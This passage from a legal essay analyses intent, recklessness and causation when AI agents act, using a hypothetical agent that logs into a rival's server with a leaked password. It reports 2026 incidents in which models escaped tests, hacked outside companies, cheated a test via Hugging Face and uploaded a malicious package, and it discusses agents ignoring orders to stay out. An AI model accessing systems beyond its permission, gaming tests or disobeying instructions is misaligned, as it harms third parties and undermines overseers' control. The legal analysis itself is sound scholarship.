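If a trader later looks at the records, learning that the program cancels most of its orders would not be enough to show intent, given Coscia's point that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of theirs. But if the trader recognised that the large orders were there to mislead and left the program on, that would be strong evidence of intent, at least for the orders that followed. A trader who avoids looking is a harder case. The Singapore judges treat deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge, but this does not cover a trader who has never had a reason to be suspicious.

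The test in *Quoine* fails at a similar point. Suppose B2C2's software had no fallback price, and had instead learned from past trades to ask for more when orders were scarce. If it had then asked for 10 bitcoin on 19 April, the court could not have asked why the programmer had set that price, because nobody would have set it. Boonen also could not have known that only a mistaken person would accept the offer, because he would not have known the software would make it. B2C2 would win almost automatically, unless someone had noticed the problem before the trades or had trained the software to look for other people's errors. Low and Mik's worry that a party could avoid the law of mistake by using software would then be justified, although Lord Mance's test would work as before.

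The trial judge in *Quoine* wrote that a court looks at what the programmer of trading software knew, whereas for a kitchen blender it looks at what the person who put in the ingredients knew. But he expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

### Why determinism is the wrong dividing line

Jonathan Tan (2022), in *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, considers the case the judges left open, in which programs trade without human supervision and keep learning as they trade. (This is not the Tan who wrote with Seng about AlphaGo.) A neural network, which passes data through layers of weighted connections, may respond differently to the same market next month because its weights have changed. Tan argues that actual knowledge will be hard to prove against someone who trades through such a program,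 so the equitable rule about what a party *should* have known becomes crucial.

Tan counts a network as deterministic if its weights stay fixed after training, because in theory it will always give the same output for the same input. This definition is correct, but it is a poor guide to intent, because nobody chose the individual outputs of a fixed network either. Its programmer could run it a thousand times on the same input, get a price of 10 bitcoin every time, and still be unable to explain that price.

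If Park had added a random delay of a few milliseconds before each cancellation, Coscia's programs would no longer have been deterministic, but they would have been just as incriminating. Their rules would still have shown that the large orders were not supposed to trade.

The majority in *Quoine* did not distinguish between a program that gives repeatable outputs and one whose outputs a person has specified. The two properties usually occur together in traditional software, so the judges had no reason to separate them, but only the second justifies looking to the programmer's state of mind. UNCITRAL's guide equates deterministic systems with rule-based ones, but it also draws a more useful distinction between systems that carry out predefined *actions* and systems that work towards predefined *objectives*.

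That distinction fits the price-list example. The script in Version 1 contains a line that enters the stolen password, and a prosecutor can read that line to the jury, just as Coscia's prosecutors could describe his cancellation rules. In Version 3, the employee's message gives the agent an objective and does not mention passwords. If the developer could make the agent repeat exactly the same break-in every time, an investigator could study the agent more easily, and a user who had seen the first break-in would know what to expect from the second. But the employee's original instruction would still not include the break-in.

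### Prices that software recommends

Recent litigation over pricing software has mostly been about competition law, which often requires proof of an agreement between rivals. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), hotel guests complained that competing hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had licensed the same software, which recommended room prices. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claim, holding that the licences themselves did not restrain competition between the hotels, which were free to ignore the recommendations. The court did not have to decide what anyone intended by a price that software had calculated.

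The US Justice Department took a more direct approach to RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage could train its models on landlords' non-public data only if the data were at least 12 months old, and its software could not use competitors' non-public data to set rents while running. A regulator can check compliance with such rules by examining the company's data and systems, without determining whether anyone intended the software to raise rents.

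## Intent: what the user can be said to have meant

The RealPage settlement avoids the question of intent by regulating data. A prosecutor cannot avoid that question under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US hacking law, which requires intentional access. The statute's wording changed from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986, and the Senate committee behind the change said it wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access.

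An early case under the Act involved software that found its own targets. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he had planned and crashed machines across the country. Morris argued that the prosecution had to prove he meant to cause damage, but in *United States v. Morris* (1991) the Second Circuit held that only the access had to be intentional, and upheld his conviction. He had not chosen the individual computers, but he had written a program to enter computers he had no permission to use.

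So the software's choice of victim is no defence. The employee who wants the rival's price list has a better argument in Version 3, where the software also chose whether to break in.

### The four versions, grade by grade

The table shows what a prosecutor could prove about the employee from the facts of the example. Under the Model Penal Code, a higher grade of fault also satisfies any lower one, so a person who acts on purpose counts as reckless too. The Code does not bind federal courts, but they often use its terms.

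| Version | Purpose | Knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A script that logs in with a stolen password | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. An agent with permission to use the stolen password | Yes, if a conditional purpose counts | Yes, on the same basis | Yes | Yes |
| 3. An agent and the goal only | No | Only if the employee was practically certain it would break in | If the employee was aware of a serious risk | If a reasonable user would have noticed the risk |
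| 4. An agent and an order to stay out | No | Only if the employee was practically certain it would disobey | If the employee knew that such orders often fail | If a reasonable user would have done more than give an order |

Purpose stops being provable between Versions 2 and 3, although this depends on what the employee believed about other ways to get the prices. "Get me the price list by Friday" is an innocent request if the employee thinks the prices are in a catalogue. If the employee knows the rival keeps them only behind the login and will not share them, the same words come close to ordering a break-in. Leaving the means to the agent helps the user only if the user thought there was a lawful way to do the job.

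Knowledge is hard to prove in Version 3, because few users could be practically certain what an agent would do on a particular job. Even a user who was certain might have a defence, because Congress removed the word "knowingly" from this provision to make the test stricter, although American courts often accept knowledge as a form of intent.

The employee can still be reckless in Version 4. Like Bodoh's fence, the order is evidence that the employee saw the danger, so their awareness of the risk may be easier to prove than in Version 3. The order is a much weaker defence if the employee has seen this agent ignore similar orders.

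None of this matters for the break-in itself, because reckless entry is not an offence under the Act. The Act punishes recklessness about *damage*, but only after an intentional entry. If the agent in Version 2 deletes the server's logs, the prosecutor needs to show only that the employee knew of a serious risk of that kind of damage. In Version 3, that offence does not cover the same deletion, because the employee never intended the entry.

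### Conditional intent

The employee in Version 2 might say that they never decided on a break-in and only let the agent use the password if it had to. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar excuse in *Holloway v. United States* (1999). The federal carjacking statute requires an intent to cause death or serious injury. Holloway's accomplice testified that they had planned to take cars without hurting anyone, but that he would have used his gun if a driver had given him a "hard time". The Court held, by seven votes to two, that this conditional intent satisfied the statute.

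The Model Penal Code has the same rule, with an exception for conditions that remove the harm the offence is meant to prevent. "Log in if the rival agrees" falls under the exception, so it is not a plan to hack anyone. "Log in if the catalogue is out of date" is still a plan to hack, because an old catalogue does not reduce the harm to the rival. Conditional intent therefore clearly covers Version 2.

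It does not cover Version 3. Suppose the prosecutor can prove that the employee is unscrupulous and would have approved using the leaked password if the agent had asked. That is evidence of what the employee *would* have decided, whereas Holloway's accomplice had decided before he met any of the drivers. An instruction to get the list "whatever it takes" is somewhere in between. People say this to colleagues without inviting them to commit crimes, so a jury would want more evidence, such as an earlier job in which the employee used the same words, learned that the agent had broken in, and thanked it.

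### Wilful blindness

Courts also have a rule for people who avoid confirming what they already suspect. Under the Model Penal Code, a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must also take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The case involved a Hong Kong company that had copied a French rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying.

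The rule is useful in Version 2. If a colleague hands over a password that the employee strongly suspects is stolen, and the employee deliberately avoids asking, a court can treat the employee as knowing that the access is unauthorised. In Version 3, however, the break-in has not yet happened when the employee assigns the job, so the employee cannot be wilfully blind to it at that point. Once the agent is inside the rival's server, an employee who mutes its progress reports for fear of what they might contain could be wilfully blind from then on. Even then, the rule would only let a court treat the employee as having known about the break-in, not as having wanted it.

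Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, take the idea further, arguing that a deployer may be culpable on this basis for declining to test how an opaque system behaves under stress when such tests are available. That seems too generous to prosecutors. Failing to run a test is usually just careless, and *Global-Tech* was meant to keep careless and even reckless defendants out of the category. Mukherjee and Chang, by contrast, say of copyright that a user's general instruction is no evidence of wilful blindness. This is right about the first job a user gives an agent, but by the tenth the user may have seen enough odd results that not asking about them is a choice.

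### Five break-ins in 50,000 tasks

So far the question has been what one employee knew about one job. A firm that runs agents on a large scale may know a great deal about its jobs as a whole while knowing very little about any single one.

Suppose an agent breaks into somebody's system once in every 10,000 tasks, and a firm runs 50,000 tasks a year. The expected number of break-ins is five a year. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one break-in during the year is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000, or about 99.3%.

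| Tasks | Expected break-ins | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

If "practically certain" means 99%, the firm knows that its agents will break into something this year. Yet if ten employees each run 5,000 of those tasks, none of them knows that their own tasks will cause a break-in, and on any single task a break-in is extremely unlikely. Under the Model Penal Code, a person knowingly causes a result if he is practically certain that "his conduct" will cause it, but the Code does not specify how much conduct to count.

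In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), Kenneth Simons distinguishes *individualised* from *statistical* knowledge and argues that statistical knowledge does not by itself carry the same blame. Someone who pulls a lever, practically certain that it will kill the person underneath, is normally a murderer. A construction company may know from long experience that putting up a large building will injure or even kill somebody, but hardly anyone would call it a murderer when a worker dies. A builder who puts up twenty towers instead of one makes a death more certain without treating any worker worse. If the risk on each tower was acceptable, building more towers does not amount to something like intentional killing.

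The Restatement (Third) of Torts is cautious for similar reasons. It counts substantial certainty of harm as intent, but a comment suggests limiting this to cases where the defendant knows that the harm will happen to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group in one area.

A terrorist who leaves a bomb in a railway station knows that someone will die, but not who. This is a good objection to requiring a known victim, but the bombing is a single act that is almost sure to kill, whereas the firm's 99.3% comes from combining the risks of 50,000 acts that are each almost sure to be harmless.

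The firm's critics can answer that it made one decision, to use the agent for the year's work, and that this decision was almost sure to cause a break-in. Both descriptions are accurate. *Crime and Culpability* (2009), by Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, offers a way to avoid choosing between them. Gervais and Nay cite the book for the view that criminal law should punish the creation of risk. On that view, the risk the firm imposed on other people and its reasons for imposing it matter more than whether it "knew".

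Treating these cases as recklessness seems the better approach, because recklessness requires an *unjustifiable* risk. A court can therefore weigh the 49,995 useful tasks against the five break-ins, consider what it would have cost to prevent them, and distinguish a firm that ignored a cheap safeguard from one that had tried everything. The knowledge standard has no such test built in, so a judge who held that statistical knowledge was enough would have to find another way to acquit builders and road engineers.

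The firm may also know less than the arithmetic suggests. If it saw one break-in during a trial of 10,000 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. At the lowest rate, the chance of any break-in in 50,000 tasks is only 12%. The tasks are also unlikely to be independent, because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same circumstances, so a year's work might produce twenty break-ins or none.

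That clustering can also count against the firm. Suppose its records show that all five break-ins were among the ten jobs where the agent met one rival's login page, a rate of one in two. An employee who has read the records and sends the agent back to that page exposes a known victim to a serious risk, and cannot rely on the figure of one in 10,000.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, models from four developers entered outside organisations' systems during tests. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. This surprised the agents' creators.

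Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. According to its own account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), its Claude models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The models broke into real systems, and one, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It called this behaviour misaligned, meaning it departed from what the developer wanted. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. British government testers reported a separate incident, which is not one of the four.

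Meta confirmed that one of its models had also entered another company's systems, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed that its own model had done the same, and The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) that the model had entered three companies' systems.

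In August, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law would be clear if a person had done this, but that no one could yet say who is liable for an autonomous agent. The official action reported by early December was regulatory: the European Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. To bring a hacking charge in the United States, a prosecutor would have to prove intent by a human or a company, and the prospects of proving it differ between the incidents.

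In Anthropic's cases, the testers wanted the models to break into computers, but they thought those computers were part of the exercise. An instructor who orders recruits to fire at a row of dummies has not ordered them to shoot a person who has wandered behind one, and the testers' mistake gives them the same kind of defence. How much discretion the models had hardly matters. The human failing was the misconfiguration, which looks like the "careless" access that the Senate committee wanted to exclude.

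The OpenAI incident is closer to Version 3, or to Version 4 if the agents were instructed to stay inside the test. They could have left it without anyone wanting them to. Their goal was to do well on the test, and they found on their own that hacking Hugging Face was a means to it.

Anthropic's word "recklessly" describes how its models behaved and should not be read as an admission of legal recklessness. A model that carries on despite signs that a target is real may be reckless in the everyday sense, but legal recklessness depends on whether a *person* noticed the danger and went ahead. If a tester had watched the same signs appear on a screen and let the exercise continue, that would be much stronger evidence of it.

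The incidents matter more for future cases. Four companies have now confirmed the danger, so a developer that runs a similar test in 2027 without checking the network cannot plausibly say that nobody had thought of it. That moves the developer from negligence towards recklessness, and a statute that punished reckless deployment could apply. The developer would still lack intent, because nobody runs a test hoping that the model will attack a stranger.

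### Whether opacity is the problem

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, attributed the difficulty to opacity. A machine-learning system may reach decisions in ways that neither its creator nor its user can explain or predict, and Bathaee argued that legal tests of intent then have nothing to apply to. Bathaee proposed a sliding scale, on which courts would keep the usual tests for transparent or closely supervised AI and relax them as a system becomes more opaque and autonomous.

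The first difficulty with this is that intent can often be proved even when the instrument is opaque. Courts convicted people who acted through a dog and through a five-year-old child with a bottle of poison, though nobody could inspect the reasoning of either. In Version 2, the employee's permission to use a stolen password would be just as incriminating even if the agent were completely inscrutable.

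Transparency does not solve the problem in Version 3 either. Even if a complete record of the agent's internal workings proved that it used the leaked password because that was the quickest way to the list, the prosecutor would still have no evidence that the employee wanted the agent to do so. The intent is missing because the employee delegated the choice.

Opacity does matter for the lower grades of fault. A user who cannot tell how an agent works is less likely to be aware of a specific risk, which makes recklessness harder to prove. Opacity could also help hide that a developer had trained a model to look for leaked passwords. But relaxing the test of intent for opaque systems would leave the employee in Version 3 worse off because of how opaque the developer chose to make the agent, a choice the employee had no part in.

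### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that if liability depends on intent and AI programs have none, people could escape liability by using a program where they would once have used an employee. They think people should not be able to lower their duty of care this way. They emphasise that the program is never the responsible party, and that the aim is to make it easier to hold humans and companies to account.

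Ayres and Balkin borrow two techniques from existing law. One is to ascribe an intention to someone regardless of what they were thinking. Tort law already treats a person who is substantially certain of a result as if they had wanted it, and Ayres and Balkin would presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. The other is to measure conduct against an outside standard, usually that of a reasonable person. Where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably.

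In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for online threats must prove the person had some awareness that the words were threatening, because otherwise people would be afraid to say lawful things. Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that the law has no reason to give a program the benefit of this subjective test, which asks what the speaker was actually thinking, because a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

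Their examples come from defamation and copyright. If a language model invents a criminal record for someone, they would ask whether its designers took reasonable care over training data, filters and testing, much as a court does with a defective product. But they say a user who designs a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, acts with *actual malice*, the state of mind US law requires for a public figure's defamation claim. So they apply the subjective test to what a person chose to do and the objective one to what the program added.

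That division works well in a claim for damages but badly in a criminal court. If the human is always the responsible party, as they assume, then the human goes to prison, and the human does have liberty to protect. Applied to the hacking statute, a reasonableness test would let a court convict the employee in Version 3 of a serious offence for not having thought about passwords. A cautious firm might respond by giving up lawful uses of agents, the kind of chilling effect that worried the Court in *Counterman*.

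Their rule against gaining an advantage by substituting a machine also leads to a different result here. If a freelance researcher had used the leaked password without telling anyone, only the researcher would be guilty of hacking. A court that convicted the employee because an agent did the same thing would impose a higher duty on people who use machines than on people who hire humans.

The Constitution also limits the presumption about foreseeable consequences. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), a trial judge told the jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The Supreme Court held that the instruction was unconstitutional because the jury might have thought it relieved the prosecution of proving intent. A court could hardly use a similar presumption about an agent's acts to convict the agent's user.

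The presumption could be useful in a civil claim. Employers are liable for some deliberate wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if nobody else at the firm intended them. The hacking statute allows victims to sue, and if a court attributed to the agent an intention to enter the rival's server, it might hold the firm liable on the same basis. But in the Amazon case, the Ninth Circuit took the view that such software is only a tool. A tool cannot commit the wrong for which an employer would be liable, so legislators would probably have to authorise the claim.

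### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay object to Ayres and Balkin's starting point. They think it is a mistake to ask whether an AI system really has intentions, because intent in law has never only described a person's mental state. They call it a "normative tool" for deciding which promises are binding, allocating blame, and identifying conduct that deserves closer scrutiny.

People who favor judging intent by outward conduct find their best evidence in contract law. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable buyer to think he was serious. When an AI agent negotiates for a firm, a court can apply the same test without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

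They separate three questions, which they describe as layers. *Status* is whether something is a legal person with rights of its own, and they do not think AI systems should be. *Attribution* is whether a court should treat a system's conduct as intentional for the purposes of a particular rule. *Governance* covers the arrangements for managing risk and paying victims, such as insurance. For attribution they propose five factors:

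- how far the system chose its own strategy;
- whether it kept to a goal despite obstacles, which they also tested in experiments;
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it;
- how opaque it is;
- how dangerous or sensitive the setting is.

A system's conduct might count as intentional in a tort claim but not in a criminal one, which Gervais and Nay regard as an advantage.

The theory is persuasive about contracts but blurs three things that courts do. In a contract case, the judge applies an *objective* test, so a party's private thoughts do not matter. In most criminal cases, the jury *infers* a real state of mind from circumstantial evidence, as it did from Coscia's cancellation rules. With companies, the court *imputes* one person's state of mind to another. Gervais and Nay argue that because juries nearly always have to infer intent, it appears to be constructed. But a jury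 may also have to infer who was driving a car, and who was driving is still a matter of fact.

*Morissette v. United States* (1952), which Gervais and Nay cite, illustrates the problem. Joseph Morissette collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them for scrap. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them, but the trial judge told the jury that this was no defence. Gervais and Nay are right that the Supreme Court's opinion recognises that intent usually has to be inferred, but the Court reversed his conviction because the jury had to decide what he actually believed.

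The same confusion affects the five factors. If an agent keeps trying new ways to get the price list, that is evidence that its conduct is directed at the list. Mukherjee and Chang similarly propose using an AI's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent. In Version 3, nobody disputes that the list was the goal, because the employee asked for it, but this doesn't show that the employee wanted a break-in. The first factor makes the problem worse, because greater freedom in choosing a strategy strengthens the case for calling the agent's conduct intentional while weakening the evidence that the employee, who would be punished for it, intended it.

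Gervais and Nay are aware of the danger. They refuse to give an AI system a guilty mind of its own, describe criminal law as a backstop, and would base most prosecutions on the decision to deploy a system despite a known risk. That is ordinary human recklessness, so the claim that intent can exist without a mind adds little to their theory in a criminal court.

### Companies as a precedent

Their strongest precedent is corporate criminal liability, under which a company can commit crimes that require intent even though it has no mind. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction after its managers paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The Court reasoned that the managers were acting for the railway when they set rates, so a court could impute their acts and purposes to it. Some states require the person at fault to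 be a senior officer, but federal courts generally do not.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit approved a jury instruction that the bank knew whatever its employees collectively knew. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that amount, and the bank had not filed the reports required for large cash withdrawals. Under the instruction, if one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the bank knew both.

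This could matter for a company that tests its own models. Suppose one engineer knows that a model attacks every system it can reach, and another knows that the test network is connected to the internet. Neither knows that the model is about to attack a stranger's system, but a court could combine their knowledge and find that the company knew.

The precedent has limits. Later courts have been wary of collective knowledge, and combining employees' aims is different from combining what they know, because ten employees who each want something innocent do not together want a crime. The method also works only within a single company, so it would not combine a developer's knowledge of how an agent tends to behave with what a customer's employee wants from a rival.

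More basically, when a court imputes intent to a company, it relies on the intent of a human being. The railway's managers meant to pay the rebates. In Version 3, the employee wanted a price list and the agent logged in with a leaked password, so no person at the firm intended to hack. Congress could still decide to treat the agent's conduct as the firm's intention. This would be less troubling than convicting the employee, since a company cannot go to prison, but it would be a new rule that punished the firm for something no person there had meant to do.

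## Causation: whether the agent's choice breaks the chain

Even where a court finds fault, or the law requires none, a defendant is normally liable only if they caused the harm. People who used an AI agent can argue that the agent's decision to break in, rather than their instruction, was the cause.

### The easy half

Factual causation is rarely in doubt. If the employee had not asked for the price list, the agent would not have looked for it, and the rival's prices would still be private. That is true in all four versions of the example, including Version 4, where the employee told the agent to stay out. Each version therefore meets what lawyers call the *but-for* test, because the harm would not have happened but for the instruction.

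Under the test, too many people count as causes. The break-in in Version 3 would also not have happened if the developer had trained the agent differently, or if the rival had changed the leaked password. Legal causation reduces the number of people who count.

The but-for test is harder to meet in negligence claims, because the victim has to show that the harm would not have happened without the *careless part* of the defendant's conduct. Asking for a price list is not careless. If the complaint in Version 3 is that the employee should have told the agent to stay out, the court has to decide whether the agent would have obeyed. In Version 4, the agent disobeyed such an order. An employee whose agent would have disobeyed might therefore defeat a complaint about failing to give the order, but not a complaint about using that agent at all.

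### Free, deliberate and informed acts

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the classic account of legal causation in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They argued that judges, like other people, trace harm back to a free, deliberate and informed human act and go no further. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives an example drawn from a 1910 Kentucky case. Anne negligently spills petrol, and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law treats Anne's spill as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he acted maliciously. The House of Lords relied on the same idea when it cleared the supplier in the case of the drug user who injected himself.

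Read literally, the rule requires a human act, so it excludes software. That limit is sensible because a court that excuses Anne can still hold Bob liable, whereas if an agent's choice also broke the chain, the victim might have nobody to claim against. Mukherjee and Chang argue that when a developer builds an agent with dangerous tendencies, the agent's later infringement is that risk coming true rather than an intervening cause.

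However, a thing does not need legal standing to break a chain of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* notes that, in law, the agency behind a harm can be that of an animal or a company. Hart and Honoré also thought that an extraordinary coincidence could break the chain. If an attacker injures someone and a tree then falls on the ambulance and kills the victim, the attacker has not legally caused the death, even though the tree, like software, has no legal standing.

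Burgess (2026) bases the argument in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* on Promise Theory, a theory of cooperation between independent agents. The paper was written after that summer's reports of agents escaping their test environments. Burgess argues that nobody can make another person catch a ball, so the catcher is responsible for the catch. Likewise, the software that runs an AI agent does not have to act on the language model's recommendations, so the software is responsible if it does.

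As a legal rule, this would have acquitted Catherine Michael, because both the nurse and the five-year-old could have left the laudanum alone. Burgess also gives an agent's owner "ultimate responsibility" for the agent, so a person or company still answers for the harm.

If a freelance researcher had chosen to use the leaked password, that choice would probably have broken the chain of causation. If an agent's identical choice does not break it, the employee is worse off for having used software. This seems acceptable in a claim for compensation, because someone has to bear the loss and the employee's firm chose a helper that cannot pay. In a criminal trial, the employee's lack of intent is usually a defence already.

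The agent's choice is therefore more like the falling tree than like Bob's malice. It breaks the chain only if it was unusual enough, which depends on what the user could foresee.

### Foreseeing a kind of harm

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, in sections that Mukherjee and Chang rely on, uses a *scope-of-risk* test. Defendants are liable only for harm that results from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. An intervening act, even a deliberate crime, does not protect them if it was one of those risks. English judges reached a similar result in *Stansbie v Troman* (1948). A decorator left a client's front door unlocked while he was out buying wallpaper, and a thief stole jewellery from the house. The thief acted freely and knowingly, but the court held the decorator liable because burglary is the reason for locking a door.

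A defendant generally has to foresee the *kind* of harm but not how it comes about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have predicted an explosion, but a paraffin lamp can obviously burn a child, so the House of Lords held the Post Office liable.

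Much depends on how broadly a judge describes the harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slid into a bath of extremely hot liquid at a factory. Shortly afterwards, an unexpected chemical reaction threw the liquid over a worker. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and dismissed the claim. It is hard to explain why an explosion counted as burning in another case while this eruption did not count as splashing.

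Suppose the rival sues over Version 3, leaving aside whether negligence law protects a price list at all. If the employee was careless, it was in giving an agent internet access without limiting which accounts it could use. The obvious risk was that the agent would enter a system without permission, and it did. The employee did not have to foresee that it would find this password on that website. A judge who described the harm as "the use of a leaked password found by software" might decide otherwise, but *Hughes* is authority against describing it so narrowly.

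In Version 4, the employee might argue that nobody expects software to disobey a direct order. If giving the order was a reasonable precaution, the employee was not negligent and causation does not matter. If the order was not enough, because this agent often ignored such orders, then disobedience was the risk that made relying on the order careless. Either way, treating the agent's disobedience as an intervening act has little effect on whether the employee is liable.

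The test excludes some harm. If the break-in sets off an alarm at three in the morning and the rival's security manager crashes a car on the way to the office, the employee's instruction is a but-for cause of the crash. The test still excludes the crash, because the risk of car accidents is not why people should keep agents out of other companies' servers.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Computer scientists have tried to define causation precisely enough to calculate it. In 2001, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of *actual cause*, meaning the cause of a particular event. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified that definition.

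The starting point is a model, which lists the relevant facts as variables and gives an equation for how each depends on the others. A candidate X is then a cause of an effect if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the effect both happened.
2. If X had been different, and certain other facts had stayed as they actually were, the effect would not have happened.
3. X contains nothing unnecessary, so no smaller part of it would meet the first two conditions.

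The second condition, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, means that the effect φ would not occur if X took a different value x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values w. W can be empty, in which case this is the but-for test.

Holding other facts fixed helps identify the cause when there is a backup. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. The bottle would have broken without her throw, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock did not hit the intact bottle. If that fact is held fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No similar choice of fixed facts makes Billy's throw a cause.

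Version 3 needs five variables, each of which is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not:

| Variable | Meaning | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| I | The user asks for the price list | Given |
| T | The developer trains the agent to use any password it finds | Given |
| P | A password for the rival's server is exposed online | Given |
| A | The agent logs in | A = I × T × P |
| C | The agent copies the list | C = A |

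All five variables were 1. Changing any of I, T, P or A to 0 makes C 0 as well, so the instruction, the training choice, the exposed password and the login are all causes. The earlier causes work through the agent's act, so the act doesn't cancel them. For Version 4, one could add a variable for the order to stay out. The agent ignored that order, so it does not appear in the equation for A and is not a cause of anything. The instruction is still a cause.

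Real agents can behave differently from one run to the next, which seems to conflict with such definite equations. Halpern addresses a similar problem, since lightning does not always start a fire. He includes whatever made the difference on that occasion in the background facts.

The but-for test fails when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose the sales and purchasing departments each send an agent to get the list, and both agents copy it at the same moment. The equation is now C = max(A₁, A₂), so the list would still have leaked if only one department had sent an agent. Each department could therefore say that its own instruction made no difference.

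Under the 2015 definition, the two instructions together are the cause, and each is part of it. Under the earlier versions, each instruction is a full cause, because those versions allow us to suppose that the other was never given. In a more detailed model, with separate variables for a leak through sales alone, purchasing alone or both, each instruction is a full cause under the 2015 definition too.

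American tort law already treats both as factual causes. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a test that explains why. Under this test, a fact is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of facts that was sufficient for the harm. Halpern objects that the test never defines "sufficient". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoned tea and a person who drinks it look sufficient for a death, so Claire would seem to have caused Pamela's death, even though David killed her. A causal model can avoid this result by including a separate variable for whether Pamela was still alive when the poison would have taken effect.

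### Ranking and sharing responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* added a measure called *degree of responsibility*, which equals 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. In an election won 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. If the vote is 11–0, five others would have to switch first, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

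In the Version 3 model, the user, the developer and whoever exposed the password each have a degree of 1, so these numbers are not shares of a total. With two departments, each has 1/2, and with ten, each would have 1/10. A court could not use these degrees directly to divide damages, since a victim's claim against one wrongdoer should not shrink to a tenth because nine others did the same thing.

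*Degree of blame* is a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely each seemed to them. If the employee thought there was a one in twenty chance that the agent would use somebody's password, the employee's degree of blame is 0.05. The developer has never heard of this rival, so its degree of blame for this break-in is near zero, but its degree of blame for a break-in by some customer's agent somewhere could be close to one. Halpern leaves open whether to use what people actually believed, which suits questions about intent, or what they should have believed, which suits negligence.

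In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) rank causes by how normal the alternative would have been. They discuss an experiment in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen and the receptionist runs out. Only assistants are allowed to take pens. Participants rated their agreement that each person caused the problem on a scale from −3 to +3, averaging 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. A repeat of the experiment found a smaller gap. A world in which the professor obeys the rule is more normal than one in which the assistant goes without a pen, so the professor's act ranks higher as a cause.

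In Version 3, this ranks the training choice and the login above the instruction, because asking for a price list is ordinary and using a stranger's password is not. In Version 2, the employee's permission to use a stolen password moves up the ranking. A cause also weakens as the chain gets longer. In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a match ignites a cask of rum, the ship burns, its insurer loses money and a ruined executive commits suicide. Many more unusual conditions must hold for the match to lead to the suicide than for the insurer's loss to do so. The same would apply to a user whose agent hires a second agent, which hires a third.

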